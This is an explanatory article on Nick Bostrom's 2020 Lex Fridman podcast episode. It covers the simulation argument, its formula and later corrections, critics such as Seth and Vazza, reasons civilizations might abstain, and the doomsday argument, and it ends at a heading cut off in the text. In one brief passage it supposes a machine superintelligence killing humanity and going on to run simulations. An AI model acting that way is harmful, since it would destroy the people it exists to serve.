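# Nick Bostrom on the Lex Fridman Podcast (2020): the simulation argument and superintelligence

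## The episode and the two assumptions behind it

Nick Bostrom is a philosopher known mainly for an argument, published in 2003, about whether humans might be living in a computer simulation, and for the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about machines with much greater general cognitive ability than people have. In March 2020 he directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford concerned with humanity's long-run prospects. Late that month the computer scientist Lex Fridman released a conversation with him as episode 83 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, then called the Artificial Intelligence Podcast. They had recorded it before the coronavirus outbreak. The institute has since closed. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) reports that a four-paragraph closing statement replaced its website on 16 April 2024. *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*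 (Al-Sibai, 2025) recounts that Bostrom called the closure "death by bureaucracy".

The timed outline for the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Nick Bostrom* allots about 87 of the 117 minutes to simulation and related puzzles, including about 17 on the doomsday argument, which uses probability to suggest that humanity may end sooner than people expect. Superintelligence gets under 18 minutes, and utopia and the meaning of life share the rest. Existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential) and the value of the long-term future are large parts of Bostrom's work, but neither has its own slot and both come up only briefly.

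Fridman begins by asking what the simulation hypothesis is. Bostrom defines it as the claim that we are literally living in a computer simulation. Under this hypothesis, an advanced civilization built many computers, and our surroundings, our brains and everything we feel exist because one of those computers is running certain programs. It could work like today's computers, only with more memory and processing power. Quantum computers might help, but Bostrom doesn't think they are necessary. He distinguishes the hypothesis from the simulation argument, which concludes only that at least one of three propositions is true, one of which is the hypothesis.

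Technological maturity is the stage at which a civilization has developed nearly all the generally useful technologies that are physically possible ("99.9%" of them, Bostrom suggests). He guesses that such a ceiling exists and that a civilization might get close to it fairly soon after building superintelligence. The simulation argument requires only that a civilization eventually reach a certain level of computing power, so it doesn't depend on either guess. Reaching that level could take 500 years or 500 million, though taking longer leaves more time to go extinct first.

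An ancestor simulation is a simulation of people like us and those we think lived before us, detailed enough that the simulated people are conscious. Bostrom contrasts these people with the background characters in a video game, which are bodies with a simple mechanism for moving them about. Ancestor simulations are therefore possible only if a computer running the right program can have experiences and a mature civilization can build a computer powerful enough to run that program.

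### Can a computer have experiences?

Substrate-independence is the view that a mind depends on computation, which neurons or chips can carry out equally well. Bostrom (2003), in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, takes this as given, while admitting that some philosophers dispute it. He relies only on a weak version, in which a computer would have experiences if it replicated the computational processes of a human brain in fine detail, for example at the level of individual synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. He does not need substrate-independence to be a necessary truth, or every program that behaves like a human in all situations to be conscious. Chemicals smaller than a synapse clearly affect thinking and learning, but he assumes that they change experience only by changing the computation.

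In the episode, Bostrom describes a simulation of 100 billion neurons, connected as in a human brain and with the same connection strengths, that behaves as that person would have. "I think that would be conscious," he says. He is much less sure how far one could simplify the computation and still have a conscious system. He says a program that just keeps adding one probably has no experiences, but one with a sophisticated attention mechanism, representations of its own thinking and a global workspace (a shared store that makes information available to the whole system) possibly has some.

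This uncertainty returns when they discuss the experience machine, Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a tank that could give you the illusion of any life you liked. Fridman mentions that he has made robot vacuum cleaners scream, and that they soon seemed conscious to him. Bostrom grants that a short exchange is easy to fake, since a recorded "hello" is enough, but many days of deep, open-ended conversation are harder. A companion who responds convincingly in every respect may perhaps be workable only by running a second conscious mind. If so, simulators could not save much by filling a world with unconscious extras. In an interview for Thought Economics' *AI Safety*, Bostrom says that because people know so little about the criteria for moral status, he does not think it is clear that all existing AI systems lack it.

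The most developed recent objection to substrate-independence comes from Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex. He argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness more plausibly depends on being alive than on computing. Engineers design computers so that software is separate from hardware, and the same program gives the same result on any suitable machine. Seth finds no such separation in the brain. Nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal, diffuses freely through cell membranes, so an artificial neuron would have to detect it at an unworkable number of places. Some neurons fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging metabolic by-products, which ties their signalling to their chemistry. Digital computers also need constant error correction to keep every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0, and this uses a lot of energy.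 Brains use so little energy that, if they compute at all, their computations are probably inseparable from the tissue that performs them.

Defenders of substrate-independence usually reply with a thought experiment about neural replacement. Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did, so the person's behaviour never changes. It seems odd that losing one neuron would dim the person's experience, or that experience would fade away completely while the person went on talking about it as before. Defenders conclude that the silicon brain is conscious. Seth, following the philosopher Ned Block, answers that this argument assumes its conclusion. He says that if the material matters, experience would change along the way, and the person might not notice. He also doubts that exact replacements are possible and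 thinks we learn little by imagining them. He claims only to have made the computational view less plausible, not to have disproved it.

The biological details are less of a problem for Bostrom than for someone who wants to put chips in a living head. An ancestor simulation would include the nitric oxide along with everything else, so it would only need more computing power, and mature civilizations have plenty. Seth's deeper suggestion, that experience is not a matter of computation at any level of detail, would defeat Bostrom's argument if it were true. People who hold this view often say that a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet. A reply in the discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* is that a simulated calculator really does add. The two sides disagree about whether a mind is more like the hurricane or the calculator, so neither comparison settles the question on its own.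 Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth cites might not be unique to living things, in which case a machine could have them too.

Credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1. Someone whose credence in substrate-independence is 0.5 therefore cannot consistently have a credence above 0.5 in the simulation hypothesis, the claim that we are conscious programs, however much computing power becomes available in the future.

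### Is there enough computing power?

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom bases his hardware estimates on designs that known physics allows. The engineer Eric Drexler outlined a computer the size of a sugar cube, built atom by atom, that would perform 10²¹ instructions a second. Another estimate, for a computer with the mass of a large planet, is 10⁴² operations a second. Bostrom treats these figures as lower bounds because future engineers may do better.

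The cost of a brain is less certain. Scaling up from a piece of nervous tissue whose function researchers have reproduced on a computer, the circuitry that sharpens contrast in the retina, gives about 10¹⁴ operations a second for the whole brain. Counting synapses and how often they fire gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. The senses add almost nothing, because they deliver only about 10⁸ bits a second. For all of human history, then:

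- 100 billion people × 50 years each × 30 million seconds a year = 1.5 × 10²⁰ seconds of human life
- 1.5 × 10²⁰ seconds × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second = 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations

The paper gives the result as 10³³ to 10³⁶, which is about fifteen times too low. Bostrom adds that a planet-sized computer could simulate every human mind so far with under a millionth of a second's work. At the top of the corrected range, it would need fifteen millionths.

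The argument doesn't depend on this. Even if a complete human history takes fifteen millionths of a second to simulate, one such computer can run about 67,000 of them every second, or nearly six billion a day, and a mature civilization might own many of these computers. If Seth's metabolic details meant that each brain took a million times more computation to simulate, a full history would take the machine fifteen seconds.

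But these calculations cover only brains, not the world around them. Bostrom concedes that simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level is infeasible without radically new physics. He argues that the simulators need to render only what somebody observes, as a video game draws only what is in the player's view. They can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and store distant stars in highly compressed form. When someone looks through an electron microscope, the simulation can generate suitable detail. On the podcast, he gives the example of the microphone in front of him, whose individual atoms need not be simulated. If someone notices an anomaly, the simulators can edit that person's memory, or go back a few seconds and run the scene again.

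The 2003 paper acknowledges an exception. People build devices that rely on microscopic events they don't observe, and then check the results. Computers are the main case, so the simulation may have to track them continuously, down to their individual logic elements. Bostrom adds in a footnote that simulating our machines might eventually take more computing power than simulating our nervous systems.

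Bostrom uses dreams to argue that a realistic simulation could take relatively little computing power. A three-pound brain, asleep and with no apparent effort, produces a world that the dreamer usually takes for real, so planet-sized computers refined over aeons should do so easily. Bostrom (2025) adds in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that dreamers are fooled even though they know what waking life is like, whereas a simulated person may never have known anything else. The comparison is good evidence that minds are easily convinced, but weaker evidence that a consistent world takes little computing power to simulate, because dreams are full of absurdities that the sleeper fails to notice, and no dream has to withstand thousands of physicists comparing their measurements.

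### A physicist's objection

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza has tried to put a price on a consistent world. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, starts from the principle that information is physical. There is a limit to how much information a region of space can hold, and erasing a bit costs at least a certain amount of energy, which rises with temperature. Assuming a computer as cold as empty space, about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, he works out what it would take just to load three simulations:

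| What the computer simulates | Smallest detail (cm) | Information (bits) | Energy (erg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe, full detail | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰⁸ |
| Earth, full detail | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁵⁹ |
| Earth, low resolution | 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10³⁵ |

The visible universe contains about 2.7 × 10⁷⁸ erg, which is too little for the first simulation. The second would use up the mass of a star cluster, and roughly as much again at every step.

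With the low-resolution Earth, Vazza tries to address the idea that a simulation could leave details out. He bases the level of detail on neutrinos, particles that pass through the entire planet almost without interacting. The most energetic one he could cite, from a single detection reported in 2025, had an energy of around 10¹⁷ electronvolts. That corresponds to a wavelength of 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ cm, and Vazza infers that the simulation must resolve the Earth's interior at least that finely. Loading the simulation takes only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes, but running it is much harder. Light crosses 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ cm in about 4 × 10⁻³² seconds, so each simulated second needs more than 10³¹ steps. Vazza finds that even a black hole, the fastest computer that known physics permits, would take geological ages to simulate one second. Neither parallel processing nor quantum computing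 overcomes this limit.

Simulating one second of Vazza's Earth, with 1.65 × 10⁵¹ bits updated at every step, would take about 4 × 10⁸² operations. Bostrom's figures give at most 1.5 × 10³⁷ for all human lives so far combined. Nearly all of the difference comes from simulating rock instead of people. In his FAQ, Bostrom names Vazza's paper and says that critiques of this kind "miss the point" because a comprehensive simulation isn't needed. Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on Vazza's paper in the same journal. The companion essay *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* makes the same objection as Bostrom, arguing that only experience needs to be simulated and that this requires coherence only where someone is looking.

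Vazza considers a version that simulates only brains. He thinks that a shared and consistent experience needs a consistent model of the world behind it, and that this model soon has to cover the whole planet once people start doing experiments. This step matters most, and he asserts it more than he argues for it. To satisfy physicists, a simulator has to make a neutrino detector's records agree with one another and with the laws the physicists have worked out, which does not obviously require following each particle through the Earth's mantle. But nobody in this exchange has calculated how much computation it would take to keep every instrument on Earth in agreement, so Bostrom's confidence that it would take little also rests on plausibility.

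Another reply is that the simulators' physics may differ from ours. Bostrom makes this point in the 2003 paper and again in the episode, and Vazza largely concedes it. When Vazza let six physical constants vary at random across twenty orders of magnitude, he found combinations that would make the low-resolution Earth feasible, but all of them were far from the values we measure. He thinks we can't use physics to draw any conclusions about universes with entirely different laws.

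The appeal to different physics also seems to count against the argument, since Bostrom's own estimates of computing power come from the physics we observe, and simulated physics might be no guide to the real thing. Bostrom's FAQ answers that if we are not in a simulation, the physics we observe is real and the estimates stand, and if we are in one, simulations are evidently possible. Even so, the appeal fits poorly with ancestor simulations in particular, because descendants recreating their own past would presumably give it roughly the physics they live under. For simulators like that, the case has to rest on rendering only what people observe.

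## The simulation argument and its three alternatives

If a computer can have experiences and mature civilizations have computing power to spare, Bostrom argues, then at least one of three propositions is true. In the episode they are roughly these:

1. Extinction: almost all civilizations at our stage of development die out before reaching technological maturity.
2. Abstention: almost no civilization that reaches maturity runs ancestor simulations.
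3. Simulation: we are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

The argument doesn't establish which of the three alternatives is true, and people often forget this. Fridman says that extinction and abstention both feel unlikely to him, so his mind goes straight to the idea that we are probably simulated. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, attributes that conclusion to Bostrom and leaves out the other two alternatives.

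The extinction and abstention alternatives are both claims about nearly all civilizations. A meteorite could wipe us out in a few years without making the extinction alternative true, because almost all other civilizations would have to die out too, though not necessarily from the same cause. Bostrom thinks the universe is very big and perhaps infinite, so it probably contains many civilizations. If ours were the only one, our extinction would be enough to make the alternative true.

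The alternative that mature civilizations choose not to run simulations is an equally strong claim. A lack of resources can't explain that choice, because a mature civilization could run many simulations with a tiny fraction of its resources. Bostrom says that if any small group felt like doing so at some point in millions of years, there would be millions of simulations.

### The formula

The Bostrom paper of 2003 turns this into arithmetic with four quantities:

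- f_P is the fraction of human-level civilizations that survive to maturity.
- f_I is the share of mature civilizations in which the society as a whole, or at least someone in it, has both the wish and the means to run many ancestor simulations.
- N_I is the average number of ancestor simulations that an interested civilization runs.
- f_sim is the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations.

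Suppose that H people live in an average civilization before it matures. Each ancestor simulation replays that history, so it also contains H people. Averaged over all civilizations, including the ones that die out, there are f_P × f_I × N_I simulated histories for every real one. H then appears in every term and cancels:

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

In a pessimistic case, one civilization in a hundred matures, one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations, and each interested civilization runs a million. The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100, so f_sim is 100/101, or about 99%. Almost everyone is simulated even though only one civilization in ten thousand runs any simulations.

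The simulated share is low only if f_P × f_I is tiny. The last row of the table uses about six billion histories, the number that one planet-sized computer could run in a day on Bostrom's hardware estimates.

| Simulations per interested civilization (N_I) | f_P × f_I at which half of people are simulated | f_P × f_I at which 1% are simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 99,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 99 million |
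| 6 billion | 1 in 6 billion | 1 in 594 billion |

"Almost all" therefore has to mean something much stronger here than usual. In the pessimistic case, 99% of civilizations die early, 99% of the survivors abstain from running simulations, and 99% of people are simulated, so by ordinary standards all three alternatives are true. The argument allows this, since its conclusion is only that at least one is true. But extinction and abstention keep us out of a simulation only when they are nearly universal.

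### The 2011 error

H cancels only if civilizations that run simulations have, on average, as many people before maturity as civilizations that don't. Nobody had noticed this for eight years when Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, pointed it out. Marcin Kulczycki is a mathematician at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków. Their counterexamples have one huge civilization that never matures alongside smaller ones that do. Suppose the huge one has 10¹⁵ people, and 99 others have 10¹¹ people each, all mature, and run 10 simulations apiece:

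- By the formula, f_P = 0.99, f_I = 1 and N_I = 10, so f_sim = 9.9/10.9, or about 91%.
- Simulated people: 99 × 10¹¹ × 10 = 9.9 × 10¹³.
- Unsimulated people: 10¹⁵ + 99 × 10¹¹ = 1.01 × 10¹⁵.
- True simulated share: 9.9 × 10¹³ out of 1.11 × 10¹⁵, or about 9%.

In this universe, 99% of civilizations mature and every mature one runs simulations, yet most people are not simulated. All three alternatives are therefore false, a combination the argument was supposed to rule out.

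Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs, either of which they think is enough. One is to assume that the two kinds of civilization don't differ astronomically in population before maturity, and they suggest a limit of a factor of a million. If simulating civilizations have 100 billion people before they mature, the others would need to average more than 10¹⁷ to exceed that limit. Even with 20 billion people alive at a time, that would take five million generations, or some 100 million years, and they think a species like ours would either mature or die out well before then.

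The other repair uses what we know about our place in history. Suppose we rank everyone by how close their birth was to the making of the first processor to run at one megahertz, and you are number one billion. Each history contains at most one person with that rank, so a huge civilization that never matures can no longer dominate the count, however long it lasts. This repair assumes that a good share of the histories that lead to simulations contain such a person, that the other histories don't contain vastly more of them, and that nothing else we know shows that we are outside a simulation.

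Both repairs needed correction. While trying to put the argument into formal logic, Wehr (2017) found, in *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, that the appendix to the 2011 paper mistakenly uses a much stricter limit than the factor of a million stated in its text. With the stated factor, and with 99% as the standard for "almost all", the proof works only if a "significant number" of simulations means more than about 990 billion. The abstention alternative then becomes the claim that almost no mature civilization runs that many simulations, so a civilization that ran a billion would count as abstaining. This is much easier to believe than the claim that almost none runs any.

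Bostrom's hardware estimates make 990 billion simulated histories seem more feasible. Even at the highest estimate of the computation needed to simulate a brain, one planet-sized computer would run that many in under six months. Wehr also gives a more modest version, which assumes equally many people in our position in civilizations that mature and in those that don't. Then at least 99% of civilizations never mature, or at least half of the mature ones run fewer than about 200 simulations, or most people in our position are simulated. It's easier to see what one would have to believe to escape this version than the original.

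### Dividing up the probability

In 2003 Bostrom thought it sensible to divide credence "roughly evenly" between the alternatives, which gives the simulation hypothesis about a third. Harris reports in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom's figure in 2005 was around 20%, and that the philosopher David Chalmers suggested roughly 25% in 2022. When Fridman asks about equal shares, Bostrom answers that they aren't necessarily the best-supported assignment and that he has tended to avoid the question. In his 2025 FAQ Bostrom gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" but no number, partly because a number would look more precise than it is. He notes that people who accept the argument often find it obvious which alternative is true but disagree about which one, and he thinks many of them are overconfident.

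An even split is a weak guide because it depends on how one counts the options, and counting them adds no evidence about civilizations. The astronomer David Kipping, whose calculation drjo discusses in *Living in a Simulation*, puts the chance that we are simulated below 50%, approaching that figure as the number of simulations grows without limit. This result follows from starting with even odds on whether simulations exist at all. Extinction and abstention then share one half, whereas Bostrom's even split gives them two thirds.

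Some critics would give the simulation hypothesis a probability of zero. According to Открытые системы's *Ученые* (2026), a report in the Russian computing press, researchers at the University of British Columbia base their argument on incompleteness and undecidability theorems, which show that a rich enough logical system contains truths it cannot prove and that no algorithm can solve certain problems. The researchers conclude that a complete description of the universe requires "non-algorithmic understanding", so no computer could be producing the universe. But a computer can run a program without being able to prove every truth about it, and ordinary computers run programs whose eventual behaviour no general method can predict. Bostrom's simulators also don't need a complete description of the universe, only one good enough for the people inside.

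Evidence about extinction is easier to imagine. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Bostrom says that the closer we get to maturity, the less room there is to die out first, and the less likely it is that almost all civilizations fail to reach it. Reaching maturity would be strong evidence against such widespread failure, because our success would be a ten-billion-to-one fluke if one civilization in ten billion got through, but unremarkable if half did. Getting closer is much weaker evidence, because the danger may lie in the last few steps, and Bostrom grants that a threatening new technology could raise the probability of failure again. Wehr thinks we should also consider the state of our own world. We live on a single planet with several large nuclear arsenals, which may be typical of civilizations that don't last.

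An AI takeover would not by itself make the extinction alternative true. Bostrom explains that a machine superintelligence that killed us might reach technological maturity itself, and might then use some of its resources to run ancestor simulations. The formula depends on whether anything that grows out of a civilization like ours reaches maturity. The abstract of the 2003 paper obscures this by referring only to the extinction of the human species. A takeover could still affect the abstention alternative if the AI were more or less interested than we would be in simulating people like us.

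### Why would everyone abstain?

Bostrom tells Fridman that there is much we don't understand about what mature civilizations would want. Today, someone who wants pleasure has to do something like earn money and go to a good restaurant. With enough control over their own minds, people could produce the pleasure directly, and many of their current goals would disappear. Nearly every civilization would probably build superintelligence before it could run many ancestor simulations. It might then discover strong reasons, which we are too limited to see, for or against some course of action, and all civilizations might discover the same ones.

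The 2003 paper suggests that beings that far beyond us might learn nothing from simulating their ancestors, might find recreation an inefficient way to get pleasure, or might all come to see the suffering in such simulations as a reason to forbid them. Bostrom isn't convinced by the moral explanation, because we tend to regard the existence of the human race as a good thing, and because a moral consensus would have to come with a ban that worked on everyone. Wehr finds it more persuasive, since a faithful replay of history includes all the torture. He would support pre-emptive military action against any institution planning one. Each of these explanations has to hold almost without exception. If one civilization in a hundred matures, and each one interested in running simulations runs six billion, then only one mature civilization in 60 million has to be interested for half of all people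 to be simulated.

Self-preservation might be a strong enough motive. Greene's *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* starts from the fact that a simulation inside a simulation still runs on the outermost computer. If simulated people build their own simulating machines, and the people inside those do the same, the demand for computing power has no limit. Programmers today usually kill a runaway program. Simulators could instead alter the simulated physics so that such machines don't work, or alter the people so that they don't want to build them, but either change would spoil the simulation for anyone using it to study what might have happened in history.

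Greene illustrates the danger with a computer scientist, Margaret, who has written a program that simulates millions of versions of her past and shuts down any version in which she decides to run the program. She now has to decide whether to run it, but she doesn't know whether she is the original. Running it is worth 1 to her if she is the original and −1 if she is simulated, and not running it is worth 0.

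Every Margaret has the same reasons, so if she decides to run the program, the original probably did too, and she is almost certainly a copy. With a million copies, her chance of being the original is about one in a million, and the expected value of running the program is very close to −1. This calculation uses evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence about one's situation. Causal decision theory counts only what a choice causes, and its advice is less clear. Running the program looks more dangerous as Margaret becomes surer that she will run it, and safer as she becomes surer that she won't. Some causal decision theorists think this leaves her with no stable answer.

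We are less certain than Margaret that running simulations would get us shut down, but Greene thinks that even a small chance is enough reason not to run them. If physicists had found even a 0.001% risk that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the world, they would have needed an extraordinary reason to switch it on. Harris concludes that mature civilizations will probably abstain. Even a civilization that is not simulated cannot be sure of that, and one that creates a single layer of simulated people should expect those people to create another, until some layer overloads the system or frightens someone at a lower level into ending it. Each civilization has a selfish reason to abstain whatever the others do, unlike countries trying to give up nuclear weapons or fossil fuels, which struggle partly because each gains by holding out while the others stop.

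### Stacked simulations and basement reality

Bostrom accepts much of this picture. In the episode he says that the computer in "basement reality", the level that nobody is simulating, has to power all the simulations nested above it. If its power is finite, the number of levels is limited, and if each level adds a large overhead, most people are probably near the bottom. He had already noted in his 2003 paper that simulating even one mature civilization might take too much computing power, in which case we should expect our simulation to end when we are about to become one.

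By Bostrom's hardware figures, letting one simulated civilization run a planet-sized computer for one second would use as much computation as about 67,000 ordinary ancestor simulations. Anyone who wanted to simulate many histories would stop each one before that point. In the FAQ, Bostrom says that simulators could limit a civilization's computing, or end the civilization soon after its computing became excessive, without necessarily ending the individuals in it. Most civilizations would then be "leaf nodes", which are simulated but never run simulations of their own.

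This weakens the case for abstention. If simulators care about the total amount of computing, they have a reason to stop any civilization that builds planet-sized computers, whatever it uses them for, so refraining from ancestor simulations adds little safety. Greene replies that other uses need a large but predictable amount of computing, while simulations that create further simulations need an unpredictable amount. But a civilization could also keep its demand predictable by running a fixed number of ancestor simulations and stopping them all before maturity. Greene answers that simulators who do this have a reason to suspect that someone is doing the same to them. The fear of being shut down then remains, but it depends on a guess about other simulators' rules rather than on the limits of their hardware.

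The more civilizations share this fear, the less reason each has for it, because if all of them are too frightened to simulate anyone, nobody is simulated. A civilization that worked this out might go ahead, and only a few would need to do so to fill the universe with simulated people. Greene and Harris can answer that even a small remaining doubt is enough to hold back a cautious civilization that could lose everything. Their argument is a good reason to think abstention more likely, but it is much harder to believe that the fear would restrain all but one civilization in many millions, including every rich eccentric and every AI in them. Greene acknowledges the problem of individuals acting alone, and replies that a civilization unable to control such people would probably have already destroyed itself with some other technology.

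Greene also worries about experiments that could prove we are simulated. Physicists have proposed looking for traces of a computational grid in high-energy cosmic rays, and if they found proof, our history might diverge from any real one and lose its value as research. Bostrom agrees that a conclusive test is probably best avoided, but he doubts that anyone could design one whose result the simulators couldn't fake. He and Greene both think that merely discussing the question is safe, because unsimulated people would discuss it too. Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) adds that the simulators have probably wondered whether they are simulated themselves, so they are unlikely to panic whenever people in their simulations wonder the same thing.

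The 2003 paper suggests that we may hope to be in a simulation, because that would make it less likely that nearly every civilization dies out before reaching technological maturity. But if simulators tend to end their simulations just before the simulated civilizations mature, Bostrom thinks our best hope is that almost all mature civilizations choose not to run any.

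## Am I one of the simulated? Indifference and the doomsday argument

Bostrom's formula gives the fraction of a whole population that is simulated. It takes another step to get from "most people with experiences like ours are simulated" to "I am probably simulated." Bostrom and Joe Rogan kept returning to this step in the second half of their September 2019 podcast conversation, and Fridman asks Bostrom to go through it again.

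Rogan objected that we might come early. Perhaps someone will create huge numbers of simulated people one day, but nobody has yet, and we are the originals. In his FAQ, Bostrom calls this Rogan's notorious "fourth option" and agrees that it is possible, but asks how probable it is. To the simulated people, it would also seem that nobody had built such simulations yet. If everyone in that position guesses that they come early, almost all of them are wrong. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Bostrom adds that the count includes everyone who will ever live, and that life on some planets may have started a billion years before life on others. So we can infer little about whether simulating machines exist from the fact that we have none. And if nobody ever builds them, either the extinction or the abstention alternative is true, so coming early is not a separate fourth possibility.

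### The bland indifference principle

This answer relies on the bland indifference principle. If you can't tell which of two groups you belong to, your credence in belonging to each should equal its share of the total. With ten simulated people for every unsimulated one, your credence that you are simulated should be 10/11, or about 91%. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom writes this as Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x, meaning that if you knew that a fraction x of people with human-type experiences were simulated, your credence that you are simulated should also be x. The principle applies only if nothing you know makes your own experiences more or less likely than other people's to be simulated.

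Bostrom defends the indifference principle with an analogy. Suppose 60% of people carry a certain sequence in their "junk" DNA, and the sequence has no visible effects and no known link to any trait. Unless you have had your DNA sequenced, your credence that you carry it should be 60%. The carriers have different personalities and memories from yours, but that doesn't matter because those differences have no known connection with the sequence. Bostrom thinks the same holds for being simulated, so the simulated people need not be exact copies of you for the principle to apply.

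Bostrom also imagines everyone betting on whether they are simulated. With ten simulated people for every unsimulated one, ten out of every eleven people win if they all bet that they are simulated, and only one in eleven wins if they all bet that they aren't. But unless everyone has the same evidence, which some critics deny, this doesn't show what each person should believe.

The argument Bostrom repeats to Fridman uses a series of cases. If 100% of people are simulated, you can deduce that you are too, without using probabilities. As the share rises through 90%, 99% and 99.9%, your credence that you are simulated should rise with it towards certainty. It would be odd for your credence to stay at 50% as long as a single unsimulated person existed and then jump to 100%.

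The principle is "bland" because it applies only to the question of which observer you are. More ambitious principles of indifference, which require spreading your credence evenly over any hypotheses you can't choose between, lead to contradictions. If you know only that a cube's sides are between 0 and 2 cm long, spreading your credence evenly over the length gives a probability of 1/2 that the sides are under 1 cm. Spreading it evenly over the volume, which is between 0 and 8 cubic centimetres, gives 1/8. Bostrom's principle avoids this problem because it involves dividing credence among people, who can be counted. For the same reason, it doesn't support his suggestion of dividing credence roughly evenly between extinction, abstention and simulation, which are hypotheses about the world and not groups of people.

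### The doomsday argument

Fridman asks whether this is connected to the doomsday argument, which is also based on one's place among observers. Bostrom says the theoretical physicist Brandon Carter discovered it and the philosopher John Leslie developed it. The argument's conclusion is that we have systematically underestimated the probability that humanity will go extinct soon.

Bostrom explains the doomsday argument with two urns that look the same. One contains balls numbered 1 to 10, and the other contains balls numbered 1 to 1,000,000. Someone puts one in front of you, and you think it equally likely to be either. Then you draw a ball at random, and it is number 7. The chance of that was 1 in 10 with the small urn and 1 in a million with the large one, so everyone agrees that the odds are now 100,000 to 1 that you have the small urn.

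The argument treats humanity as an urn and your birth rank, your position in the order of all human births, as the number on the ball. About 100 billion people came before you. The exact figure depends on which ancestors count as human, but there were too few borderline cases to matter. Bostrom considers only two possible totals, 200 billion humans and 200 trillion, and starts with a 5% credence in the smaller one:

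- Starting odds, smaller total to larger: 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.
- Chance of having your birth rank: 1 in 200 billion on the smaller total, and 1 in 200 trillion on the larger, which is a thousand times less.
- New odds: 1,000 to 19, so the credence in the smaller total is 1,000/1,019, or about 98%.

At today's rate of roughly 130 million births a year, the remaining 100 billion people would all be born within 800 years. Even an optimist who began with a 1% credence in the smaller total would end with 91%, and only someone who began below about 0.1% would still think the larger total more likely.

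The calculation works only if you can treat your birth rank as a random draw. Bostrom calls the rule that permits this the self-sampling assumption. Under it, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all observers in some reference class, which here is every human who will ever live. You have to reason this way even though you already know that you are roughly the 100 billionth human and live in the twenty-first century.

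Bostrom says most people think something must be wrong with the doomsday argument, but they disagree about what. Its conclusion seems far too strong for its premises. Showing that humanity has almost no chance of reaching 200 trillion people would seem to require detailed arguments about, for example, why we can't colonize space, not just a reflection on when we were born. The obvious response is to reject the self-sampling assumption.

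But Bostrom thinks cosmology needs something like it. If the universe is large enough, someone makes every possible observation, because some people hallucinate and some instruments go wrong by chance. Suppose one theory puts the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and a rival theory puts it at 3.1. Both predict that somebody will measure 2.7, so the fact that somebody has favours neither. But on the first theory nearly everyone who measures the temperature gets 2.7, while on the second only an unlucky few do. Our measurement supports the first theory only if we can reason as though we were typical observers. Rejecting every rule of this kind to escape the doomsday argument would also mean giving up ordinary scientific inferences that are clearly sound.

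For these reasons he calls the doomsday argument inconclusive. Its result depends on the reference class, which the self-sampling assumption doesn't specify. If the class contains only people alive in the twenty-first century, both totals include the same number of them, so being one of them doesn't favor either total. Cosmologists could still compare people in this class who measure different temperatures. A narrower class might therefore keep the sound inferences and drop the strange one, but it is hard to justify choosing it on grounds other than a dislike of the conclusion.

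The simulation argument assumes much less than the doomsday argument, in which you ignore something you know, your birth rank, and ask how surprising it is. In the simulation argument, you don't know whether you are simulated. You can therefore reject the doomsday argument and still accept the bland indifference principle.

An infinite universe is a problem for both arguments, because if there are infinitely many simulated and unsimulated people, neither group has a definite share. Bostrom suggests in his FAQ using densities instead. This means drawing a sphere around the computer in basement reality that runs our simulation, finding the fraction of observations inside it that are of a given kind, and taking the value that fraction approaches as the sphere expands without limit.

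### The self-indication assumption

The main rival rule, the self-indication assumption, tells you to treat your own existence as evidence that many observers exist. Before considering your birth rank, you multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the number of people it predicts. With Bostrom's figures, this exactly cancels the doomsday update:

| Step | Odds, 200 billion to 200 trillion |
|---|---|
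| Ordinary evidence about threats to humanity | 1 to 19 |
| After allowing for the number of people | 1 to 19,000 |
| After learning your birth rank | 1 to 19 |

The credence in the smaller total is back at 5% because two effects cancel. A total a thousand times larger gives you a thousand times as many chances to exist, but it makes any particular birth rank a thousand times less likely.

Bostrom objected to this rule in his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*. Suppose physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between the two remaining theories, one of which predicts a trillion times as many observers as the other. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, since the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. His conclusion seems at least as hard to accept as the doomsday argument.

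The self-indication assumption would also change the simulation argument. Suppose you give extinction, abstention and simulation a probability of one third each, and suppose that if simulation is true, there are a million simulated people in your position for every unsimulated one. If the number of unsimulated people is the same in all three cases, the assumption multiplies the weight of the simulation alternative by about a million, raising its probability above 99.999%. People who use the assumption to escape the doomsday argument therefore get a far stronger case for being simulated than Bostrom makes.

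### Weatherson: which indifference?

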